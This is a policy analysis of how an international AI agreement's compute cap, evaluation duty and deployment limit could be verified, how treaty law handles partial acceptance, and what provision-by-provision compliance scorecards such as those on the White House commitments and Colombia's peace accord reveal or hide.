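A test result is authentic only if evaluators ran the agreed test on the right model and nobody altered the outcome. This depends largely on securing the test itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a computer that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data from both of them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a procedure in which the developer sends its encrypted model to the sealed environment, where the agreed test runs. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the result to the test and to the model's hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. B can confirm the result without holding the model, and A never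 sees the test questions, which it could otherwise train a model to pass.

Early versions of this technique exist. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Until chips are secure enough, the two governments could run the tests on computers that both guard.

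Secure testing does not fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. Scher and Thiergart think tests may still be unable to measure many important properties of AI systems, even when the results are authentic.

Authentic results don't show that A has submitted every model, since A could submit only four of its five. To find the fifth, inspectors have to check whether A has used large amounts of compute that the four models don't account for, which they already have to do to verify the cap. A and B would need compute accounting to enforce a universal evaluation duty even without a cap.

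### The deployment limit

The claim here is that no model in use has failed its evaluation. B needs the evaluation results, and also needs to know which model people are using, because a company could test a safe version and sell access to a different one under the same name.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses two ways to check that the model on sale is the one that was tested. In the first, the company runs the model in a trusted execution environment that signs a statement of which model it has loaded. In the second, called behavioural fingerprinting, outsiders compare the model's answers with a pattern they have already recorded. The signed statement is stronger evidence, but it does not protect users against a company that controls the whole signing system. *Attestable Audits* extends the use of signed statements to single answers, so a user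 could receive proof of which model produced a response and a link to that model's audit.

All this concerns models that outsiders can reach. A government laboratory could use a failed model without offering it to anyone, and Baker and colleagues note that checks on public products would miss such use entirely. If the laboratory ran thousands of chips for months, compute accounting might reveal it. If a small team used only a few copies, the activity would probably fall within the sensors' margins of error and have few witnesses. Chip features and network taps might detect small-scale use, because they record what each chip runs, but neither is ready. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers keep a model's files inside one data centre under very strong security, so that inspectors need to watch only that site. This would not work for a model whose files the developer has already published.

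In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case that matters in an agreement between A and B. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial products, which makes the deployment limit look more practical than the cap, but those products depend on the cooperation of the company running the model. Ansari also found that the training-compute thresholds in EU, American and British rules impose no obligations on how a model is used, so regulators have little practice in this kind of check.

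### What the provisions share

The table sets the three provisions against the evidence each requires.

| Evidence | Compute cap | Evaluation duty | Deployment limit | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and owner of all large clusters | Yes | Yes, to find undeclared models | Yes, to find undeclared use | All three |
| What those clusters were doing | Yes | Yes, to find undeclared models | Yes, to find undeclared use | All three |
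| Size of each training run | Yes | Only if size decides which models count as frontier models | No | Sometimes cap and evaluation |
| Proof of which model is which | No | Yes | Yes | Evaluation and deployment |
| Authentic test results | No | Yes | Yes | Evaluation and deployment |
| Which models are publicly available | No | No | Yes | Not shared |

The cap comes closest to being verifiable alone. Inspectors can check it without knowing how any model scored or which models are on sale, so A and B could verify it without the other two provisions. They would still need the compute accounting, which covers much more than training. The evaluation duty can also be verified without the other two provisions, but it needs the same accounting to cover every model. The deployment limit cannot be verified alone because it depends on the test results.

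Narrower promises can be verified with less information. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could verify a limit on the number of chips a state owns just by finding its clusters, whatever the clusters are doing. If A promises only that a particular service runs the model it claims to run, or that one named model will be tested, inspectors can check that service or model and ignore the rest of the country. For a rule on training, inspectors need to establish how much compute went into training and examine that part closely, but they don't need a full account of everything else. They might use signs such as power use and network traffic to tell training from other work. In one study that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though only where the operator was not trying to deceive it.

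The overlap makes it easier to add provisions. Once A and B have built an inventory of chips and a system for checking their use, adding a universal evaluation duty requires little more than secure testing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that would log all the traffic in and out of a data centre, so that inspectors could later test whether the declared work matches the log. The log alone would not show whether the work was lawful, but inspectors could use it for a cap, an evaluation duty, or a rule that the parties have not yet written.

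The same overlap makes the agreement more fragile. If A expels the inspectors in a dispute over the cap, B also loses its means of finding untested models. Similarly, when inspections ended under New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, the United States lost a means of checking several Russian commitments.

### The objection that inspectors would see too much

A government might accept the cap but still object to the verification measures in this table. To confirm one number about training, it would have to open almost all its large data centres to scrutiny, including those that handle medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues concede that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Ansari adds that checks on models in use raise more serious privacy problems than checks on training, because they come closer to revealing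 what individual people ask.

Baker and colleagues compared compute with the other inputs to AI development as something inspectors could count. Electricity has countless other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors would have to search almost everywhere for them. Advanced AI chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings, so inspectors can account for them while leaving most of the economy alone. Covering only clusters of thousands of chips also limits how far inspections reach. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, and a regime that had to trace clusters that small would soon reach into private homes.

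Machines can also examine the secrets so that inspectors don't have to. Baker and colleagues describe small computing centres that both sides guard. B supplies and secures the computers, and A controls all the information that leaves the building. A's models and data go in, and the only output might be "pass" or "fail". A large model can take up terabytes, so nobody could smuggle one out in such short answers. A few kilobytes could still reveal a valuable algorithm, which is a reason to keep the answers short. To protect customers' data, A could store only a sample, keep it within its own territory and delete it after some days.

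Some checks don't involve the secrets at all. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model across several groups requires a lot of data to pass between them, but answering questions in text requires little. If the connections were slowed, inspectors could be fairly sure, without reading any code, that the groups were not training a large model together.

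These answers are good, but most depend on equipment that nobody has yet built or tested against a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about the meantime because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. That makes verification possible sooner, but it also makes an agreement most intrusive in its early years, when the parties trust each other least. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, but acknowledge that these may stop an agreement before the technical limits do.

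If the provisions share equipment, A would have to accept only one inspection system instead of three, but a system that can run any test on any model could also run tests that A never agreed to. Baker and colleagues suggest fixing the permitted tests in advance and requiring several parties to approve any action that would disable chips. A government that still finds this too intrusive could agree to less, such as a limit on the number of chips it owns. Inspectors would then count the chips and have no reason to ask what they were running.

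## May a party accept only some of the parts?

A government that dislikes inspections might ask to join an agreement without them, or to accept the evaluations but not the cap. The answer depends first on what the negotiators wrote. If they wrote nothing about this, it depends on the law of treaties, most of which is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified that convention but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

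### Partial consent and reservations

Under Article 17 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (official British text, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree. Suppose state C wants to join the agreement between A and B but accept only the cap and the evaluations. If the text is silent on partial membership, C needs both A and B to agree. If the text offers a choice between provisions, C must make clear which ones it is choosing. Article 17 covers only joining; Articles 44 and 60 govern how a state may later end or suspend part of a treaty.

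C could try to reach the same result with a reservation, a one-sided statement, made when a state signs or joins a treaty, that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provisions for that state. It counts as a reservation whatever the state calls it. The default here is the opposite, so under Article 19 C may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only other, specified reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

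The other parties can then accept or object. Under Article 20, a state that raises no objection within twelve months of hearing about the reservation normally counts as having accepted it. One acceptance is usually enough to make C a party, and even an objecting state will have treaty relations with C unless it clearly declares otherwise. But every party must accept the reservation if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each agreed to be bound on the condition that all of it would apply between all of them. An agreement among a handful of AI powers would probably meet this test, so B could keep C out by rejecting its reservation.

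Reservations also work in both directions. If C excludes a provision, the other parties are released from it in their dealings with C. This suits a tariff treaty, because A can raise tariffs against C alone. It works poorly for a compute cap, because A would still be bound to B by the cap, and any training run above the limit would breach that obligation.

Parties can easily disagree about whether a reservation is compatible with an agreement's object and purpose. If A and B mainly want to slow development, C could plausibly join with a reservation to the deployment limit, since the cap would still bind it, but the same reservation would defeat the agreement if they want to keep dangerous models off the market. A reservation against inspections would prevent B from checking whether C kept to the cap, even though C would still be promising to do so.

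Negotiators can settle this in advance by banning reservations or listing the ones they will accept. Many do, which may be partly why the legal commentary *Consent to be bound by part of a treaty* calls Article 17 "scarcely relevant in practice or jurisprudence".

Negotiators can also let states choose which parts to accept, subject to a minimum. The UN's 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons has separate protocols on different weapons, and a joining state must accept at least two. Under the European Social Charter of 1961, a state had to accept at least five of seven core articles, and at least ten articles or 45 numbered paragraphs in total. Under both treaties, a state can refuse what it finds hardest but cannot join while accepting almost nothing.

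### Chapters and sections in the EU's codes

The EU has two codes of practice for AI companies, and it divided them differently. The General-Purpose AI Code of July 2025 has three chapters, and a company may sign some without the others. The transparency and copyright chapters help any provider of a general-purpose model meet its duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. The safety and security chapter concerns Article 55, which binds only the few providers of the most advanced models. xAI said in July 2025 that the copyright provisions went too far, and it signed only the safety and security chapter.

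A company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to prove that it obeys the law on that subject. According to the European Commission (2025), providers outside the code have to report their own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain why those measures are adequate, for example through a gap analysis against the code's recommendations. They may also receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. The guidance describes companies that reject the whole code, but xAI presumably faces much the same requirements on transparency and copyright.

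xAI therefore gave up a convenience, and its legal duties stayed the same. C would gain much more by opting out of a deployment limit in a treaty, since it would normally escape the duty itself. The code is a weak precedent for letting states choose among provisions, because the AI Act covers the subjects that companies leave out.

The Commission was also patient with companies that signed the code but hadn't yet done everything they promised. It published the code only about three weeks before the legal duties began on 2 August 2025. In its questions and answers on the code, it promised that during the first year the AI Office would treat these signatories as acting in good faith, would not consider them to have broken their commitments, and would help them comply fully. In its separate guidance on signing, the Commission was more cautious, writing that the AI Office would "not necessarily"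 treat a signatory that had not fully complied as in breach.

The leniency was reasonable given the timetable, but it gave hesitant companies some reason to sign everything and catch up later. During that year, a company that had carried out half of a chapter it signed could expect cooperation, while one that openly declined the chapter could expect extra questions. The period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines. No public decision yet appears to show whether the Commission treats a signatory that is behind on its commitments more gently than a company that opted out.

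The second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, came out in June 2026. Its first section covers machine-readable marks and ways of detecting them, and is for providers, who build systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Its second section covers labels on deepfakes and on some texts about matters of public interest, and is for deployers, who use such systems in their work. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company may sign either section but can't pick out single commitments, because each section contains everything a company in that role needs to comply. By September the European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories for the first section and 192 for the second. Lufthansa, Lenovo and Getty Images had signed both.

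The European Commission also warns that if a company declines this code, market surveillance authorities in different countries will assess the company's own methods individually, whereas a signatory can rely on the code across the EU. But Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the authorities still decide whether a signatory has met the legal requirements.

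The smaller the units that companies can sign separately, the less anyone can learn from a signature. With two sections, there are three ways to sign at least one, and with three chapters there are seven. If a code had twelve commitments that companies could sign separately, there would be 4,095 ways. Two signatories might then have hardly any promises in common, yet both could advertise that they had signed. A regulator would have to look up what each company had accepted before checking anything. Larger units avoid this, but a company that objects to one measure has to reject all the others in the same unit.

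Companies made little use of the choice. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole General-Purpose AI Code, and xAI was the only company that had signed only part of it. Meta could have done the same but signed none of it. The table also includes the White House Accord, which companies could only accept or decline as a whole.

| Company | General-Purpose AI Code | AI-generated content code, providers' section | White House Accord |
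|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Google | All three chapters | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | All three chapters | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Not listed | Signed |

### The dispute over private companies

Governments negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI wanted a different kind of choice, about whom the rules would cover. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate at a January 2024 meeting. The United States and allies including Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. They wanted companies to be covered only if their state opted them in, while the EU wanted companies to be covered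 unless their state opted them out.

Either rule would have let governments decide whether the treaty covered their companies, so the disagreement was largely about what would happen when a government did nothing. If twenty states joined and twelve of them never filed a statement, the American proposal would have left companies in those twelve states outside the treaty, while the EU's would have covered them.

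Under Article 3, every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The negotiators ended up setting no default for other private activity. There, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change that declaration at any time. So a party can choose the method but, at least on paper, can't leave companies out entirely.

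By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database showed declarations from only three of the 21 signatories. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to companies. The EU chose to do the same, through the AI Act, when it ratified the convention in Chișinău. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May. Ukraine opted for other measures, but its declaration mostly repeats the wording of Article 3 and doesn't name any. The compromise won the signatures of the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, but none of them has to choose until it ratifies, so nobody can yet tell how far the convention will apply to their companies.

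Critics think the compromise gave up too much. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text does not cover public and private actors equally, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) examined the negotiating documents and concluded that the drafters lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating private actors only indirectly.

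The convention permits only one reservation. Article 34 lets a federal state fit its duties to the division of powers between its central government and its regions, provided that the convention still binds the central government. But the drafters had already put the most contentious exceptions into the text, where every party can use them. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet released. A ban on reservations can make a treaty look stricter than it is if negotiators agreed to the ban in exchange for exceptions that apply to everyone.

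The convention was still not in force in October 2026. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so governments could in theory add a treaty on frontier models later. But a compute cap would fit the convention poorly, because a cap limits training and the convention mostly does not regulate development before a system is available for use.

### Package deals

Negotiators can avoid the question of partial membership by putting each subject in its own treaty, or rule out partial membership by putting everything in one treaty that states must accept whole. A single treaty is attractive because states can trade losses on some provisions for gains on others. As an invented example, suppose that states A, B and C would gain or lose the following amounts from each provision if all three accepted it.

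| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| Deployment limit | −2 | +5 | −3 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 | −2 |

If the three negotiate two separate treaties, both will fail, because B will refuse the cap, and A and C will refuse the deployment limit. If they negotiate one package, A and B will each gain, but C will not join, although it would gladly have accepted the cap alone. Whether A and B still want the package without C depends on how much of its value came from C's participation.

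The law of the sea has used both methods. In 1958, a UN conference in Geneva produced four separate conventions, on the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf, and states ratified whichever ones they wanted. When negotiators started again in 1973, they worked towards a single package. Coastal states would get a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and rights over fish and minerals out to 200. Naval powers would keep free passage through straits that the wider territorial seas would otherwise have closed to them. Developing countries would share in the proceeds of mining the deep seabed. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 allows reservations only where it expressly provides for them, although states may exclude a few sensitive subjects, such as sea boundaries and military activities, from its compulsory procedures for settling disputes.

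The package preserved the trade between coastal states and naval powers, and about 170 parties have now joined. But the seabed terms nearly made it fail. The Reagan administration rejected them, other industrial countries held back, and the convention came into force only in 1994, the year governments agreed to rewrite the seabed rules. The United States has still not ratified it. Yet in 1983 Reagan announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation, and he claimed a 200-mile zone off the American coast. The United States thus got most of what it wanted without accepting the seabed mining terms.

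It could do this because other states kept letting its ships through and respected its zone. A package puts pressure on a reluctant state only if members can withhold the benefits from outsiders. AI agreements have some benefits that members can withhold and some that they can't. Members can refuse to sell chips to C, as MIRI's draft proposes, but C still benefits when A and B train smaller models. C might even prefer to stay outside and catch up.

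Trade negotiators found a way to withhold the benefits from countries that refused part of a deal. A round of talks that ended in 1979 had produced optional codes on subjects such as subsidies and product standards, and many developing countries signed few of them. The next round, which began in 1986 and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), was a "single undertaking", in which governments had to accept nearly all the results together. Countries that wanted better access for their textiles and farm goods also had to accept rules on patents, copyright and services. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a country that refused the package could no longer rely on its old trading rights with the two largest markets.

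The result was a nearly uniform set of rules, with one system for settling disputes about them. Many developing countries thought they had conceded too much in return, especially on intellectual property. The method also made the next round of negotiations, which opened in Doha in 2001, harder. Nothing was agreed until everything was, so disputes over agriculture and other subjects held up the rest. In 2013, members separately adopted one uncontroversial part of the package, on simplifying customs procedures. Even the original WTO deal had left a few agreements optional, including the one on government purchasing.

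### Frameworks, protocols and a narrow core

A framework convention falls between a package and a set of unrelated treaties. States first agree on general aims and a forum for meeting, then negotiate protocols with firmer duties, which each state may accept or decline. The ozone treaties are the usual example. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer required no cuts in any chemical. In 1987, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, and they have tightened it several times since. A state must join the convention to join the protocol, but it may join the convention alone.

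Stoyanova lists the three reasons an earlier Council of Europe study gave for a framework on AI: detailed duties might be premature, states would join more readily, and rigid rules might hold back innovation. All three favour starting with soft rules, but none makes it likely that firm rules will follow. Almost every state joined the UN's 1992 climate convention, but the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set targets for industrial countries, and Canada later withdrew from it.

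Delay would also weaken a compute cap, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute. If training efficiency tripled each year and A and B spent five years negotiating the protocol, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would permit a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP to train when they signed the framework. The ozone negotiators could take two years because the chemicals did not become more destructive per tonne in the meantime.

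ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and international security, proposed a narrow binding core in July 2026. Such a core puts the firm promises first and keeps them few, so that states can accept all of them instead of choosing among them. It is hard to decide how narrow the core can be. A core with only the deployment limit would be short and easy to sign, but B could not check it without the evaluations. A core with only the cap would still need compute accounting, which is a lot to ask of a government that wanted a modest treaty.

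In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Maas and Villalobos compare a framework convention on AI with a piecemeal series of treaties that each govern an isolated issue and set up no process for making further rules. They object to the piecemeal approach mainly because it leaves gaps and gives nobody the job of filling them. They favour a hybrid with a wide scope and specific duties from the start on matters where states already agree. They accept that it would be imperfect but think it may be the most workable option.

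Separate treaties can also contradict each other. One might count only the main stage of training towards a limit while another included later refinement, so a company could correctly report different figures for the same model. States could take a dispute to whichever body was likely to favour them. Small countries would struggle to send experts to every treaty's meetings.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) are less sure that combining everything is an improvement. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* is more about institutions than treaty texts, but most of its trade-offs apply to both. A central body would have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and be cheaper for small states to attend. It might also be slow to set up and to adapt, and if it failed, no other body would be ready to take over. Breadth also conflicts with depth, because strict rules deter states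 and rules that everyone can accept tend to be weak. Whether a central body would reduce conflict between rules depends on its design. The paper concludes that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that being stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

They expected fragmentation to last and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to coordinate by themselves. Six years later there are more of these institutions, and the largest developers have signed up to most of what is on offer. That is mildly encouraging, but signing several voluntary documents with similar terms is easy. Companies would have a harder time if binding rules conflicted, and so far few rules are binding.

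A, B and C could borrow from several of these models. Their common treaty might contain only the declaration of chips and the inspections, with one protocol for the cap and another for the evaluations and the deployment limit. C could then accept only the cap protocol, and B could still check that C was complying with it. But the common treaty would contain the most intrusive provisions and few of the benefits. If C joined only the common treaty, it would be opening its data centres to inspectors who had no limit to enforce. The negotiators could require each member to accept at least one protocol (the conventional weapons treaty requires two), or allow advanced chips to be sold only to states that accept at least one.

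## What does a provision-by-provision score measure, and what does a total hide?

A signature shows which provisions a party has accepted. To show how well the party keeps them, an observer can score it on each provision and combine the scores into one figure, such as 70 percent. Every step requires the observer's judgement, even though the figure looks like a measurement.

### From a treaty text to a number

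Suppose an observer wants to score states A and B each year on their compute cap, evaluation provision and deployment limit. This takes six steps.

1. Divide the text into provisions. The evaluation provision asks each state to have its models tested and to share the results. An observer who scores these as two duties gives evaluation half of the total instead of a third.
2. Choose indicators, the observable facts that stand for each provision. Say A carries out ten large training runs, nine at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one at 5 × 10^26. Nine runs in ten respected the cap of 10^26, which suggests a mark of 0.9. But the forbidden run used 38 percent of all the compute, which suggests 0.62. If the indicator is whether A ever broke the cap, the mark is zero.
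3. Set the standard of evidence. The observer may accept A's own reports or insist on confirmation from inspectors, and must decide how to treat silence. If A shares results on four models and conceals a fifth, an observer who relies on A's list will give it 1.0 when it has earned 0.8.
4. Score each indicator. Scorers can agree more easily on yes-or-no marks, but then a run just over the cap counts the same as one fifty times larger. A scale keeps that difference, at the price of arguments over whether some conduct deserves 0.5 or 0.75.
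5. Weight the provisions. Equal weights are a choice too, since they imply that each provision matters as much as any other.
6. Add up. An average lets a good mark on one provision make up for a bad mark on another. Other formulas don't.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed scorecard of AI companies' promises covers an earlier, looser text than the White House Accord. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies.

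The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the original text. For example, the commitment on research into the risks AI poses to society became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then searched what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and used no leaks, press reports or outside analyses. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and nothing for the others.

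Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the final marks were points, so two people marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. The whole group discussed the disagreements and settled on a final mark for each. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the wording of the commitments, which never define how much is enough.

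Companies scored an average of 52 percent in the version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, and 53 percent in the detailed table of a revised version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The averages for individual commitments vary even more widely than the company scores.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
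| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangers) | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |

Model weights are the internal values that a developer sets during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. An overall average of 52 percent does not show that most companies scored zero on protecting them. The 17 percent average for protecting weights is slightly uncertain, because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the 11 companies with zero, but their table gives it full marks. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero, and correcting Palantir's score raises the average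 across the 16 companies by six points, to 23 percent.

A total also hides the fact that commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23 percent of a company's total, while rewarding outsiders has two and makes up 7 percent. If each commitment counts equally instead, the average falls from 53 to 49 percent. Google's 77 to 73 lead over Microsoft also becomes a 74 to 72 lead for Microsoft, with no change in either company's conduct.

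### Conduct that companies disclose

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed about their conduct, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in full, said nothing about them, and scored zero on all seven. The problem is worst for model weights, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators for model weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

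A point can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues chose to credit steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues were stricter about unsupported claims. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

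Scores can also mislead when a promise doesn't apply to a company. Many companies scored 100 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images because they make no models that produce either. Among the seven that do, the average was 84 percent, compared with 92 percent overall. On protecting model weights, the effect was to lower scores, since some signatories largely don't develop models and could score zero because they had little to report.

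So the 52 percent is best read as the share of the promised conduct for which companies had given the public evidence. It could underestimate or overestimate compliance. It also doesn't show what difference the promises made, because companies might have tested their models and reported the results without them. A company can raise its score by publishing more about what it already does. Wang and colleagues would welcome that, since they recommend that companies report what they have done about a commitment some months after making it.

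B could not rely on public documents to score A, because a state hiding a training run would publish nothing about it, so its documents would look the same as those of a state with no hidden run.

### Scorecards since then

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *AI Safety Index* covering nine companies in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from public material and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the published grades are averages of their opinions.

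The experts applied their own standard of good practice to the companies, regardless of what the companies had promised. This matters most when a company withdraws a promise. If a company keeps seven of its ten promises, a scorecard of promises gives it 70 percent. If it then cancels the three it breaks, its score rises to 100 percent. Something similar could easily happen with real pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches agreed danger lines, and the experts criticised them for it. Axios covered this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A and B would face less of this problem, since a treaty provision stays in force until the parties change it or lawfully leave.

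No company did better than a C+ overall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 out of 4.3 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic's C+ combines very different grades. In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, it gets a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that people might lose control of. Both are the highest grades any company received in those areas. Someone who cares mainly about loss of control would learn more from the D+ than from the C+.

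Outsiders can't recalculate the index with their own weights, because the experts' individual grades are confidential. Wang and colleagues published every mark with its justification, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the total changes. The advantage of expert opinion is that a panel can notice that a company's safety team has no power, even if the team appears in every document.

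A company's written policies are easier to score than its conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the documents in which companies explain how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. Each criterion gets a mark from 0 to 100 percent, with 10 percent for a bare mention and 50 for moderate detail. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". The score measures how much a company has promised and how clearly, so a company could score well without doing any of what it wrote.

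None of these scorecards covers the White House Accord. The Accord still has no minimum standards for the companies' controls, so anyone scoring it would have to set those standards as well as apply them.

### Averages, products and minimums

Suppose the observer scores A and B. A keeps all its training runs within the cap (1.0), shares results on nine of its ten frontier models (0.9), and holds back only one of the five models that failed their tests (0.2). B gets 0.7 on each provision. Both average 0.7, but other formulas would give them different overall scores.

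| Formula | A: 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | B: 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | the provisions are independent |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.34 | each provision makes the others more effective |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 | one failure defeats the whole agreement |
| One minus the product of the shortfalls | 1.0 | 0.97 | the provisions can replace one another |

Averaging treats a missing tenth of compliance as the same loss to B wherever it occurs, which is reasonable for provisions as unrelated as a compute cap and a duty to label images. The observer can still change the ranking by changing the weights. A leads by 0.78 to 0.70 if the cap counts double, but B leads by 0.70 to 0.58 if the deployment limit does. Two governments that want different things from the agreement could therefore accept the score for every provision and still disagree about which state did better.

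Multiplying the marks suits complementary provisions, because halving any one mark halves the total, however good the others are. The product also shrinks as the list gets longer. Ten provisions at 0.9 each give 0.35, which anyone used to averages would read as failure. To compare agreements of different lengths, the observer can take the nth root of the product of n marks. For three provisions, this gives A 0.56 and B 0.70.

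The minimum suits provisions where one failure defeats the whole, as with the four checks in compute accounting. Where provisions are substitutes, the observer should subtract each mark from 1, multiply the results together, and subtract that product from 1. A then gets a perfect score because one complete success is enough.

None of the four formulas fits the agreement between A and B exactly. The cap works largely on its own, while the evaluation provision enables the deployment limit. One could multiply the marks for evaluation and deployment, then average the result with the mark for the cap. A gets (1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.59, and B gets (0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.595. The scores are almost level again, although A has put four failed models on the market. This formula gives no separate credit for what governments learn from test results, so it probably undervalues the evaluations somewhat.

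A company's lowest mark on any commitment would be a poor total for the scores from Wang and colleagues, because neglecting one commitment, such as helping with society's greatest challenges, does not make a company's red-teaming worthless. Under that formula, 12 of the 16 companies would get zero. Anthropic, which has the second-highest average, would tie with Apple, which has the lowest, because Wang and colleagues found no qualifying evidence that Anthropic was helping with those challenges.

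### Colombia's 578 stipulations

Researchers on civil wars have scored peace agreements provision by provision for much longer than anyone has scored AI companies. The largest collection, the Peace Accords Matrix at the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, covers 34 comprehensive agreements to end civil wars, with yearly scores for up to 51 types of provision, such as disarmament, electoral reform and the return of refugees.

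The institute applies a finer version of the method to Colombia, whose government signed a peace accord with the FARC guerrillas in November 2016. University of Notre Dame's *Launch of the Kroc Institute's Tenth Report on Colombian Peace Accord Implementation* (2026) explains that the accord gives the institute the main responsibility for monitoring its implementation. The researchers divided the text into 578 commitments, which they call stipulations. That number took some judgement, since Peace Insight's *Understanding the implementation of the Colombian peace agreement* gives an early count of 588. Each stipulation scores 0 if it has not been started, 1 for minimal progress, 2 for intermediate progress and 3 if it is complete.

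The Keough School of Global Affairs, which houses the institute, reported that 21 percent of the stipulations were complete by May 2018. The school's later summary for the accord's fifth year and the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute releases eighth report on Colombian peace agreement implementation* show how progress then slowed. The last column below gives the average mark as a share of the maximum of 3.

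| Date | Complete | Intermediate | Minimal | Not started | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 21% | 9% | 31% | 39% | 37% |
| November 2021 | 30% | 19% | 37% | 15% | 55% |
| November 2023 | 32% | 19% | 39% | 10% | 58% |

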